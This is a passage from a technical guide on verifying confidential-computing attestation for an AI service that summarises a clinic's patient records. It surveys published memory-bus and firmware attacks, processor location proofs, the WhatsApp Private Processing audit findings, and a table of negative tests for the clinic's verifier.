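3. The CVM and an NVIDIA H100 GPU produce the answer.
4. The software hashes the answer and adds the GPU's attestation token to its measurements.
5. It puts the type of operation, the challenge and the measurements into the report data, then requests a quote.

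The evidence therefore connects a particular answer to a particular prompt and model. For a chat, it also covers the earlier messages.

Large training datasets are harder to verify because they stay on a disk that the host controls, and the training software reads records in random order. The host could change a record after the software had hashed the whole file. PAL*M instead hashes each record as the software reads it. The hash includes the record's position, which exposes a host that returns the wrong record. PAL*M then multiplies the hashes and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a 2,048-bit prime, so the order of reading doesn't affect the result. For example, with 23 as the prime, three records that hash to 5, 7 and 11 have a product of 385 and a remainder of 17. If the host swaps in a record that hashes to 8 instead of 7, the remainder becomes 3.

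The researchers ran each test five times and compared PAL*M with the same work in a TDX CVM without these measurements. They report overhead as a share of the total time with measurements. The table gives the increase relative to the time without them, so its figures are larger.

| Task | Without PAL*M | With PAL*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, data on disk | 258.1 minutes | 261.7 minutes | 1.4% |
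| Training GPT-2, data on disk | 401.2 minutes | 425.0 minutes | 5.9% |
| Session of 50 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B | 227.0 seconds | 256.2 seconds | 13% |
| Preparing a dataset on disk | 236.1 seconds | 378.6 seconds | 60% |
| Computing statistics on a dataset on disk | 331.7 minutes | 577.0 minutes | 74% |
| Single-prompt test, Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 198% |

Hashing took 27 seconds in the single-prompt test and 28 seconds in the 50-prompt session, so the 15-gigabyte model must have accounted for nearly all of that time. Producing the attestation took less than a second. A service that hashed the model once, after loading it into protected memory, could probably attest each summary in a small fraction of the time measured in the tests.

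PAL*M would help the clinic detect a service that had quietly switched to a cheaper model, but not the attack in memory, because an intruder can copy a record without changing the prompt, the model or the answer. An intruder who controls the kernel could also feed false hashes to the measuring software. The evidence arrives only after the service has processed the record, so the clinic can withhold the next record but not that one. The researchers checked the protocol with Tamarin but treated the CVM and its GPU as a single unit and did not model a change of GPU.

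### A renewal schedule for the clinic

The schedule below assumes that the clinic sends 200 records an hour for eight hours a day.

| Subject | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time from nonce to verdict | 30 seconds | The TDX part took about 1.4 seconds in Rudy's test, which leaves room for the GPUs and a slow network |
| Attestation of the CVM and all GPUs | Renew every 10 minutes, stop after 15 | At most 50 records depend on one check |
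| Age of the verdict | 15 minutes, even if the token is valid for longer | An eight-hour token would cover 1,600 records |
| Overnight batches | A new check and data key for every 500 letters | The 20 checks for 10,000 letters add about half a minute |
| Collateral | Early version, refreshed daily | New patch levels and revocations arrive within a day |
| Missing fixes | 30 days from disclosure, or none if attackers already use the flaw | The provider needs time to install and test updates |
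| Restart of the CVM | Every night and after each security patch | An intruder in memory sees at most one day's records without breaking in again |

When evidence is renewed every ten minutes, the TDX part takes about 0.2% of the time, and there are five minutes for retries before the cut-off. The main drawback is that a verifier outage of more than a few minutes will stop the flow of records, so a clinic that can't wait needs a second verifier. With these limits, a server with a known flaw could stay in use for 30 days and 15 minutes, compared with more than 395 days under the defaults.

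The choice of a nightly restart is a judgement, because the tests do not show how long intruders stay. A service that shares its CVMs among many customers may agree only to weekly restarts, which would leave up to 8,000 records exposed over five working days.

The clinic also needs a way to confirm the restart, because a TDX quote does not contain the launch time. The clinic could publish a new random value each evening and have the measured start-up software record it as the first event in RTMR3. The register returns to zero only when a CVM starts, so a CVM that is already running can't put the new value first. The next morning, the clinic can replay the log and refuse any server whose first entry is an old value.

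## Allowing for forged evidence and unknown locations

All the checks so far assume that a genuine processor signs only true statements. Since September 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken that assumption, either by stealing a signing key or by making a processor sign false measurements. A forged quote can pass every check on its contents, so the clinic also needs to know which machine signed it and who guards that machine.

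### Attacks on the memory bus

Servers with TDX or SEV-SNP encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who records the traffic between the processor and its memory can therefore learn to recognise values without breaking the encryption. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) states that fixing this requires changes to the hardware. SGX on consumer processors varied the encryption with every write, but it has been discontinued, partly for performance reasons.

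The WireTap attack, published in September 2025, exploited this weakness on third-generation Intel Xeon servers with DDR4 memory. The attacker places an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its socket. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) notes that attackers with physical access have extracted the keys that sign SGX evidence.

TEE.fail extended the method to the DDR5 memory of newer servers in October 2025. It produced the stolen certification key and the borrowed GPU report described earlier. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), and some keys came from fully updated machines with trusted status. The attack also extracted keys from AMD servers with ciphertext hiding, an optional feature that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory of a CVM.

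In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues present an attack that changes what is in memory instead of reading it. They built an interposer that drops chosen writes, so the processor keeps using old data. The encryption doesn't expose this because it doesn't verify that data is current. The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding development and assembly. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but this one runs at full speed. The attacker needs one brief visit to install it, and afterwards only control of the server's software, including the hypervisor and BIOS.

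The researchers demonstrated two attacks on TDX:

- **Reading another customer's CVM.** In TDX's default memory integrity mode, each attempt has a 50% chance of switching the CVM into debug mode. The attacker can then copy its memory and restore the original setting. The clinic's check of the debug bit would find nothing wrong afterwards.
- **Forging a launch measurement.** The attacker starts a CVM with software of their choice and overwrites its MRTD with that of an approved image. The processor then vouches for the false value. This works even in TDX's stronger mode, called cryptographic integrity.

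Neither attack requires a stolen signing key.

### Software attacks on AMD servers

A cloud provider can carry out some attacks on AMD servers without physically touching the memory. ETH Zurich researchers disclosed one of them, Fabricked, in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, it lets a malicious host read and change a CVM's memory and forge attestation reports. The attack interferes with how the processor routes memory traffic during start-up.

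*Mior* (2026) presents another attack on start-up, also from ETH Zurich. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card. By redirecting some of the secure processor's writes, the attacker leaves part of the table that protects CVM memory uninitialised. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two tests:

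- The team switched on debugging for a CVM that had forbidden it, then read and wrote its memory. All 1,000 attempts succeeded.
- The team copied a harmless CVM's measurement into a malicious one, whose reports then described the harmless image.

Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding enabled. The researchers used a single Zen 5 processor. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips potentially affected but have not tested them.

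*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, from May 2026, describes a different software attack, which extracts the chip's root secret on the AMD generation codenamed Milan. An attacker who has this secret can compute the signing key for any firmware version, including the newest, and use it to produce valid reports. Confirming the patch level in the VCEK certificate, as advised earlier, is therefore not enough for a chip whose secret has been extracted.

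### What Intel and AMD will fix

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | An interposer on DDR4 memory | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail | An interposer on DDR5 memory | Intel and AMD: out of scope; AMD plans no mitigation |
| DDRop | A brief visit to install an interposer, then control of the server's software | The researchers told Intel and AMD before publishing; the exclusion of physical attacks would presumably apply |
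| Fabricked | Control of the provider's software, including the BIOS | AMD released fixes in November and December 2025 |
| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, and a PCIe device | AMD lists SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026 and planned platform firmware for December |

In its response to Chuang and colleagues, Intel said that TEE.fail did not change the company's earlier position on such physical attacks. AMD's notice on TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), likewise places physical attacks outside SEV-SNP's scope. A month earlier, in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), AMD had given much the same answer to a report on making two addresses lead to the same memory.

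The companies decide which attacks to fix by the kind of access they require, regardless of the damage they do. AMD's threat model treats the provider's BIOS as untrusted, so AMD is responsible for fixing flaws that a malicious BIOS can exploit. The clinic can respond to Fabricked and Mior by requiring newer firmware, although the fix for one does not cover the other. It must also allow for delays, because AMD sends platform firmware to server makers, who then supply the BIOS update to customers. In December 2026, a provider may still be waiting for the Mior update. But no minimum patch level will exclude a server with an interposer.

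### What one stolen key can claim

Suppose an attacker buys a single TDX server, extracts its certification key and uses an ordinary machine to run a program that copies patient records. The attacker can then sign a quote that contains the approved MRTD and the right run-time registers, and shows debug mode as off. The report data can contain the clinic's nonce and the correct exported value, because the clinic is connected to the attacker's machine.

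The ordinary certificate recommended earlier still stops most outsiders, but not a dishonest AI service.

However, the attacker can't choose which processor the key belongs to. Intel's certificate for the key contains the Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), an identifier unique to the processor. The forged quote therefore leads back to the attacker's own server, and most of the remedies rely on this.

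The clinic cannot determine where the processor is from its identifier alone. Rezabek and colleagues describe a company that runs CVMs on a reputable cloud. The company knows where its machines are, but its customers have no cryptographic way to check. When the AI service names its cloud provider in a contract, the clinic cannot check that claim cryptographically either.

### Lists of permitted processors

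The simplest remedy is a list of the processors that may handle the records:

1. The cloud provider sends the clinic a signed list of the PPIDs of its TDX servers.
2. The verifier checks the quote and follows its certificates to Intel's root.
3. It reads the PPID from the certificate and refuses the server if the PPID is not on the list.

This is more precise than accepting every genuine Intel processor, and comparing two identifiers takes almost no time. But the clinic has to trust the provider to list only machines in its guarded buildings and to take machines off the list when it sells them.

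On AMD servers, the verifier should take the chip's identifier from the VCEK certificate and check that the report contains the same one. A thief with the signing key can write any chip identifier into the report but can't alter AMD's certificate. This check doesn't work with a VLEK.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared registry so that no single provider controls the list. According to Sakurai, several independent organisations manage it and approve additions by majority vote. To register a machine, members may see it in person or attach a tamper-evident radio tag. These checks are better evidence of location than a provider's claim, but they are expensive, and a visit shows only where the machine was that day.

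### Ownership endorsements and TEE Anchor

An organisation can instead sign a separate statement for each machine. Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a file that links a platform identifier to an owner's name, usually an internet domain. The verifier compares the identifier with the one in the evidence and, if they match, adds the owner's name to its findings.

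The clinic's policy still has to compare that name with its provider's name. Under the draft, the verifier's result must not depend on who the owner is, so an endorsement naming an unknown company can pass. The signer may also be a different organisation from the owner. The clinic should therefore specify both names and get the signer's root certificate through a separate trusted channel.

An endorsement can also remain valid after the arrangement it describes has ended. Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default, and the draft has no way to revoke them individually. Bronk and colleagues recommend short validity periods, and suggest giving each group of machines its own intermediate certificate so that the signer can revoke the whole group's endorsements together. If an owner sells a server, a factory reset gives the platform a new identifier that does not match the old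 endorsement.

TEE Anchor, from September 2026, applies the same idea to SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm CCA:

1. The organisation takes the chip's identifier from verified vendor certificates or evidence.
2. It puts the identifier in a certificate, signs it with a key that leads to its own root, and publishes the certificate chain.
3. The clinic's verifier performs ordinary attestation.
4. The verifier checks the organisation's certificate chain and compares the two identifiers.
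5. It can also check the organisation's revocation list.

Sakurai ran each measurement at least 200 times. The extra check added about 5.2 milliseconds to ordinary verification for TDX, an increase of 36%. For SGX it added 5.5 milliseconds, but this was an increase of only 4.5% because ordinary verification included a call to Azure Attestation and so took longer. Checking for revocation added less than a millisecond. The clinic would hardly notice the difference, because getting a TDX quote takes far longer. The Arm test used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

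These timings don't measure how well an organisation guards its machines. TEE Anchor's threat model excludes both attackers who can reach the organisation's servers and tampering before delivery. Someone could extract a processor's key, then sell the server to a reputable provider. The provider would endorse the chip in good faith, and the seller's forged quotes would carry a permitted identifier. Sakurai suggests resetting platforms when they arrive, and lists resettable identifiers as future work.

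Sakurai also argues that TEE Anchor mitigates relay attacks on TLS, but this assumes that a CVM's key can leak only through a physical attack. Keys can also leak in the other ways described earlier. An endorsement would still be valid in a relay that used such a key, because the evidence comes from the genuine machine, so the clinic still needs the exported value in the report data.

### Linking the processor to the provider's TPM

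Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), the design that Rezabek and colleagues published in October 2025, adds evidence from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. On a bare-metal server, where the customer installs the host software, it works as follows:

1. Intel's measured-launch feature records the firmware, the host's kernel and the virtual TPM program in the physical TPM.
2. The physical TPM releases the virtual TPM's signing key only if those measurements are as expected.
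3. The CVM puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key into its own evidence.
4. The verifier checks the provider's certificate for the TPM, both sets of signed evidence and the link between them.
5. It compares measurements that appear on both sides. For instance, PCR 0 corresponds to MRTD, and PCRs 1 and 7 correspond to RTMR0.

If an operator runs the CVM at home and forwards a TPM quote from a cloud server, the measurements or the key should not match. For an ordinary rented CVM, the provider runs the virtual TPM, so the clinic must trust that the provider set it up correctly. Rezabek and colleagues accept that this guarantee is weaker.

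They built a prototype on Google Cloud's bare-metal TDX servers and proved that the design protects against relays by malicious host software. But the proof assumes that the attacker can't forge hardware signatures, and TEE.fail made such forgery possible. An attacker with a stolen Intel key could apparently rent a server from the same provider, get a genuine TPM quote, and put matching measurements and the right key hash into a forged CPU quote. A list of permitted PPIDs would block this, because the stolen key belongs to a processor outside the provider's data centre. Sakurai says Dstack has discussed combining PPID checks with a TPM.

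DCEA is also slower than a certificate check. Sakurai cites timings of about 550 milliseconds for a quote from a physical TPM and 300 for one from a virtual TPM. TPMs have had flaws of their own. The clinic can't use DCEA everywhere, because SEV-SNP lacks the run-time registers DCEA needs, and a paravisor such as Azure's keeps the two sets of measurements from corresponding.

### Revoking a known bad machine

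If somebody discovers that a key has leaked, Intel can revoke the key's certificate. An organisation can withdraw its own endorsement without waiting for Intel. The clinic can immediately delete the PPID from its list or, for an AMD chip, block the hardware identifier.

Firmware updates also limit how long a stolen Intel key is useful, because the platform gets a new certification key at each patch level. Once the old level becomes OutOfDate, an attacker who still has the server must patch it and extract the new key. Updates don't help against a root secret stolen from a Milan chip.

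All of this depends on somebody noticing the forgery, but a good one looks like any other quote, and an attacker who uses DDRop has no leaked key to find. The clinic should record the processor identifier at every check and ask the provider about any it hasn't seen before.

| Remedy | What the clinic must newly trust | Attacks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| List of processors | Whoever compiles and updates the list | Attacks on a listed machine, or with a key stolen before delivery |
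| POE | The signer and its records of ownership | The same, plus outdated endorsements |
| TEE Anchor | The organisation's signing key, records and physical security | The same as for a list |
| DCEA | The provider's TPM certificates and physical security, and the TPM | Physical attacks inside the data centre, TPM flaws and, without a PPID check, forged CPU quotes |
| Revocation | Whoever investigates and publishes the revocation | Any forgery that nobody has noticed |

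If the provider's own administrators carry out Fabricked or Mior, none of these remedies stops the attack, because the server is where the provider says it is. Only the firmware fixes help in that case.

### Whether location proofs bring back trust in the provider

Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a neutral third party. They argue that a provider has little reason to tamper with its own servers, because it would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. They still assume the provider's software may be hostile. On this view, a location proof makes cloud use reasonable again, because physical attacks are difficult in a guarded building, and if the proof fails, the clinic is no worse off than with ordinary attestation.

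The objection is that confidential computing was supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who could install an interposer despite the locks, such as a technician with access to the racks or someone handling the server in transit. Law enforcement could also compel access. An argument about the provider's revenue doesn't cover any of these cases well. A technician who takes a bribe, for example, does not bear the provider's losses.

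The objection is correct about what the proof can't do, but the clinic was already relying on whoever guards the server. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, so ordinary attestation depends on that person's honesty without identifying them. With a location proof, the clinic knows which organisation it is relying on and can rule out forged quotes from a server kept elsewhere. This is an improvement, although it doesn't protect the clinic from the provider's own staff.

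The clinic should therefore ask for a PPID list or a POE signed by the cloud provider. An endorsement signed only by the AI service would be of little use, because the service could endorse a server in its own office. The clinic should also remove any names and addresses the summaries don't need before sending the records, so that a successful forgery exposes less. If it can't accept the risk of a bribed technician or a court order abroad, it should keep the records on hardware in a building it controls.

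## Finding mistakes in a relying party's checks

All the checks described so far depend on software. Software that skips a check behaves normally as long as the server is honest, so mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. A published audit of WhatsApp's AI service gives examples from a large real system.

### The audit of WhatsApp's AI service

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them, but a language model needs the plain text to summarise them. Meta's service, called Private Processing, handles this text in CVMs on AMD servers:

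1. The phone gets an anonymous credential, which shows that it belongs to a WhatsApp user but not which one.
2. It connects through a relay run by another company, Fastly, so that Meta's servers do not see its network address.
3. At the other end is an orchestrator CVM. Before sending any messages, the phone checks the CVM's evidence and a proof, signed by Cloudflare, that its image is in a transparency log.
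4. The orchestrator checks two more CVMs, which have NVIDIA H100 GPUs. One writes the summary and the other checks its quality.

Six consultants from Trail of Bits reviewed the system from 3 to 28 February 2025. They spent two engineer-weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. They had the source code and access to deployed machines, and they treated Meta's staff as possible attackers. They attempted no physical attacks and did not review AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware. In April and May, they spent another five engineer-days checking Meta's fixes. The firm finished its report in August 2025 and discussed the findings publicly in April 2026.

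*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 issues. The table shows how many Meta had fixed before launch.

| Severity | Fixed | Partly fixed | Not fixed | All issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Medium | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Informational | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 8 | 28 |

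All eight high-severity issues concern attestation or the software it is supposed to identify. Three of the medium-severity issues could have let Meta insiders work out which user had sent a request. The auditors found no sign that Meta could read messages during processing or that it kept them afterwards.

### The eight high-severity findings

**The evidence contained no nonce**, a random value from the phone, so one report worked for any number of connections. In the auditors' scenario, Meta engineers buy an AMD processor, run the genuine image on it and use a malicious memory device to extract the CVM's TLS key. They then put the key and the old report on an ordinary machine in Meta's network, where they can read the requests that pass through it. Meta now includes the random value from the phone's ClientHello in each report, and the phone checks it. This stops replays but not the relay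 attack described earlier. Trail of Bits now recommends attesting a value derived from the handshake, and gives the draft on exported authenticators as an example.

The phone relied on the patch level in the report without comparing it with AMD's certificate. An attacker could have used a flaw from 2021 to load malicious firmware onto an outdated processor, and that firmware could have reported the newest version numbers. The phone now checks the four version numbers in the certificate against minimums in the app's source code.

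**The checks accepted any AMD processor.** Signing keys from compromised AMD processors are freely available online, and at the time of the review AMD was still issuing seven-year certificates for those chips. An insider could have used one of these keys to impersonate the service. Meta now records each server's hardware identifier at enrolment to detect later changes, and publishes a digest of each certificate. Meta considers this sufficient, but the auditors call it a partial fix because enrolment does not show where a processor came from or whether somebody had already tampered with it.

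**Environment variables from the host.** The CVM read some of its settings from an unmeasured disk supplied by the host. A malicious host could have set the variable LD_PRELOAD to load its own library with full administrator rights. In the auditors' example, the library is named evil.json and sits among the transparency proofs, where the CVM copied every file whose name ended in .json. Meta now allows only a fixed set of variables, with values of at most 50 characters. Values may contain letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes but no slashes, which rules out a full file path.

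**Unmeasured ACPI tables.** The auditors wrote a table describing a fake device and had the host pass it to a CVM. During start-up, the CVM followed the table's instructions and wrote the auditors' value to the memory address they had chosen, but the launch measurement did not change. Meta's new start-up firmware compares the host's table with an expected digest, and the launch measurement now includes that digest.

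**Outsiders could not rebuild the images.** Somebody at Meta compiled the CVM's firmware by hand and stored it internally. The auditors describe how a developer could replace it with a version that compares only the first 4 bytes of each kernel hash instead of all 32. The developer would then need about 4.3 billion attempts to find a malicious start-up file that matches, which is feasible on ordinary hardware. The altered firmware would behave normally in tests, so Meta would approve its measurement and publish it in the log. Meta now builds its images automatically and tracks the source or checksum of every binary, but outsiders still could not fully reproduce the images when the auditors checked the repairs.

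**The wrong transparency log.** Cloudflare keeps several logs for Meta, and the phone did not check which one a proof came from. An engineer could have registered a malicious image in a test log that nobody watched. The phone now accepts proofs only from a list of trusted logs. However, it does not require the proof to come from the log for the type of CVM it wants, so it could still accept an approved CVM of the wrong type.

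Meta's design included GPU attestation, but the CVMs neither collected nor verified any GPU evidence. They only switched on the GPUs' confidential mode. A malicious device could have posed as a confidential GPU, recorded the data and passed it to a real GPU with confidential mode off. The CVMs now check their GPUs and switches before the main service starts. At the time of the repair, Meta was still planning to add revocation checks.

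### Critical advisories from August 2026

Cocos AI published two critical advisories on 16 August 2026, both with a score of 9.1 out of 10. As Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, explain, its software opens an attested TLS connection between an agent in the CVM and the client's command-line program. The CVM can run on AMD or Intel hardware. The advisory titles, listed by Sardar and colleagues, identify a different failed check for each:

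- **On AMD**, the software could accept evidence with empty or missing report data. The comparison of the report data with the expected value had failed. An attacker could therefore present such a report on a connection of their own. A program can make this mistake by comparing the field only if it is present.
- **On Intel TDX**, the software could accept evidence that belonged to a different session. The check that links the quote to the connection had failed. Either a missing comparison or a comparison with the wrong value could cause this.

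Edgeless Systems followed on 24 August with an advisory for Contrast, scored between 9 and 10. Contrast generates policies that determine which container images the host may start inside a CVM, but these policies did not detect every substituted image. A client would presumably still have seen the approved policy in the evidence while a different program was running.

Sardar and colleagues cite the Contrast flaw as evidence against attestation during the handshake, but moving attestation to after the handshake would not make a policy detect a substituted image. GitLab's *Contras Affected by CopyFile Policy Subversion via Symlinks* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in Contrast's policies, listed in April, in the rule for files that the host copies into the CVM. A malicious host could overwrite security-critical files and take over the whole CVM.

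### Five kinds of mistake

| Kind | What goes wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Check left out | The software never looks at the value | WhatsApp's nonce, processor identity, log name and GPU evidence |
| Wrong field | The software checks a value that the attacker can choose | WhatsApp's patch level |
| Result ignored | The check fails, but the program carries on | WhatsApp's check on model files |
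| Failure treated as success | A missing value or an error counts as a pass | Cocos AI's empty report data on AMD |
| Unmeasured data trusted | The CVM acts on input that the evidence does not cover | WhatsApp's environment variables and ACPI tables |

Half of WhatsApp's high-severity findings were missing checks. The problem with rebuilding images is not one of the five kinds of mistake, but it makes all of them harder for outsiders to find.

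An ignored result is easy to miss because the check itself works. One WhatsApp service compared model weights and prompts with the transparency log. When the auditors altered a file, this service reported an error and stopped, but the main service started anyway. The configuration set the order of the two services but did not require the check to succeed before the main service started. The auditors also found a function that was supposed to refuse requests when the language model was switched off. It sent an error message but then passed the request to the model anyway, because a return statement was missing.

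WhatsApp's digest for a set of prompts covers the contents of the files, in alphabetical order of their names, but leaves the names unmeasured. Somebody could rename the files so that the CVM uses the prompt for short conversations on long ones, without changing the digest. Meta has not fixed this, and says that such files cannot run code.

### Negative tests for the clinic

A negative test gives software something it should refuse. Trail of Bits says such tests could have caught many of the problems it found. The tester should start from valid evidence and confirm that the clinic's software sends a made-up record. Without this step, a program that refuses everything would pass every test. The tester then changes one thing at a time and checks that the software refuses for the right reason. The tester should also watch the network to confirm that no part of the record leaves the clinic, because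 an error message does not prove that the program stopped.

The reason for the refusal matters because editing a signed quote breaks its signature. If a tester sets the debug bit in a saved quote, the verifier will refuse the quote even if it never looks at that bit. There are two ways around this:

- **A real server with the wrong settings.** For example, the tester starts the approved image in debug mode, and the processor signs a genuine quote that shows it.
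- **A test root.** The tester creates a root certificate and has a separate copy of the verifier trust it. The tester can then sign quotes with any contents.

A hosted verifier such as Intel's will not accept a test root, so the clinic has to use real servers for those tests. The clinic can still test how its own software reads tokens by signing test tokens with a key that only the test system accepts.

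The tests below are for the clinic's TDX server, with the policy and connection design recommended earlier.

| What changes | How to make the change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Use valid evidence from a test server | The software sends the made-up record |
| Signature | Flip one bit of the quote's signature | Verifier refuses: invalid signature |
| Root certificate | Send a quote signed under the test root to the production verifier | Verifier refuses: unknown root |
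| Nonce | Have the test server use yesterday's nonce | Verifier refuses: report data does not match |
| Report data | Request a quote with 64 zero bytes in this field | Verifier refuses: report data does not match |
| Connection | Use the exported value from a second connection | Verifier refuses: report data does not match |
| Debug bit | Start the approved image in debug mode | Verifier refuses: debug mode is on, although the measurements match |
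| Patch level | Use a server that lacks a required fix | Verifier refuses: OutOfDate, with no exception |
| One measurement | Add a harmless kernel start-up option, then repeat the test for each of the other registers | Verifier refuses: value not on the list |
| Event log | Delete one entry | Verifier refuses: log does not replay to the signed value |
| Revoked certificate | Put the test certificate on a test revocation list | Verifier refuses: certificate revoked |
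| Processor | Use a genuine TDX server that is not on the clinic's list | Verifier refuses: unknown processor |
| GPU report from another machine | Swap in a fresh, genuine report after the CVM has made its quote | Verifier refuses: GPU report does not match the hash in the quote |
| Number of GPUs | Leave out one GPU's report and compute the hash without it | Verifier refuses: GPU missing |
| Policy in the token | Present a valid token that lists another policy | Clinic's software refuses: required policy not met |
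| Expired token | Present a token two minutes after it expires | Clinic's software refuses: token expired |
| Unreachable verifier | Block the verifier's address | Clinic's software sends nothing on a new connection, and stops using an open one when its last check is 15 minutes old |

The GPU swap needs a second version, in which the tester gives the measured program the other machine's report before the program requests the quote. The program itself should then refuse, because it has no session with that GPU.

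A clinic that also uses AMD servers should repeat the tests on them, since Cocos AI's software failed a different check on each type of hardware. The AMD patch-level test should use a report with a new version number and a certificate with an old one.

The clinic should run the tests after every update to its software, the verifier or the policy, using production settings wherever possible. Test settings can end up in production. At WhatsApp, the auditors found that the production apps were still using the address of a development relay.

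### Errors that these tests miss

The table contains only checks that somebody thought of. If it had no row for the processor's identity, the clinic could pass every test and still accept any TDX server in the world. Changing one thing at a time also misses errors that appear only when two things change together. The 16 changes in the table form 120 pairs, which is too many to try by hand, but with a test root the clinic could automate most of them.

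To find unmeasured data, the AI service's developer has to test the server. Changing the evidence does not reveal such data, because the evidence stays the same whatever the host supplies for it. The developer should list every input from the host, change each one and confirm that either a measurement changes or the CVM rejects the input. Trail of Bits used modified hypervisors, disk images and start-up files in this way, and also sent large numbers of automatically generated inputs to the interfaces between host and CVM.

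A faulty design can also pass tests and audits. WhatsApp's repaired nonce check would refuse an old nonce, and the auditors marked the issue as resolved, but the design still doesn't stop a relay attack. Sardar and colleagues warn that security firms' reviews often omit formal analysis and so can miss subtle flaws like this one.

Tests are also unlikely to catch a deliberate backdoor, such as firmware that compares only 4 bytes of the kernel's hash. If the tester changed one byte of the kernel, this firmware would almost certainly reject it, as correct firmware would, because the chance of those 4 bytes still matching is about 1 in 4.3 billion. Somebody has to read the firmware's source code and rebuild it to find the fault.

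Tests can also miss timing errors. On 6 September 2026, Privasys published an advisory for a flaw in which something can change between the check and the use of its result. A test that changes nothing after the check will not trigger this flaw.

The tests also assume that the hardware's reports are accurate. NCC Group (2025) separately reviewed WhatsApp's service and concluded that its enforceable guarantees depend mainly on how robust AMD's and NVIDIA's technology is. If an attacker forges a quote with a stolen Intel key, the processor check is the only one in the table that can be expected to stop it, and only if the key came from a machine not on the clinic's list.
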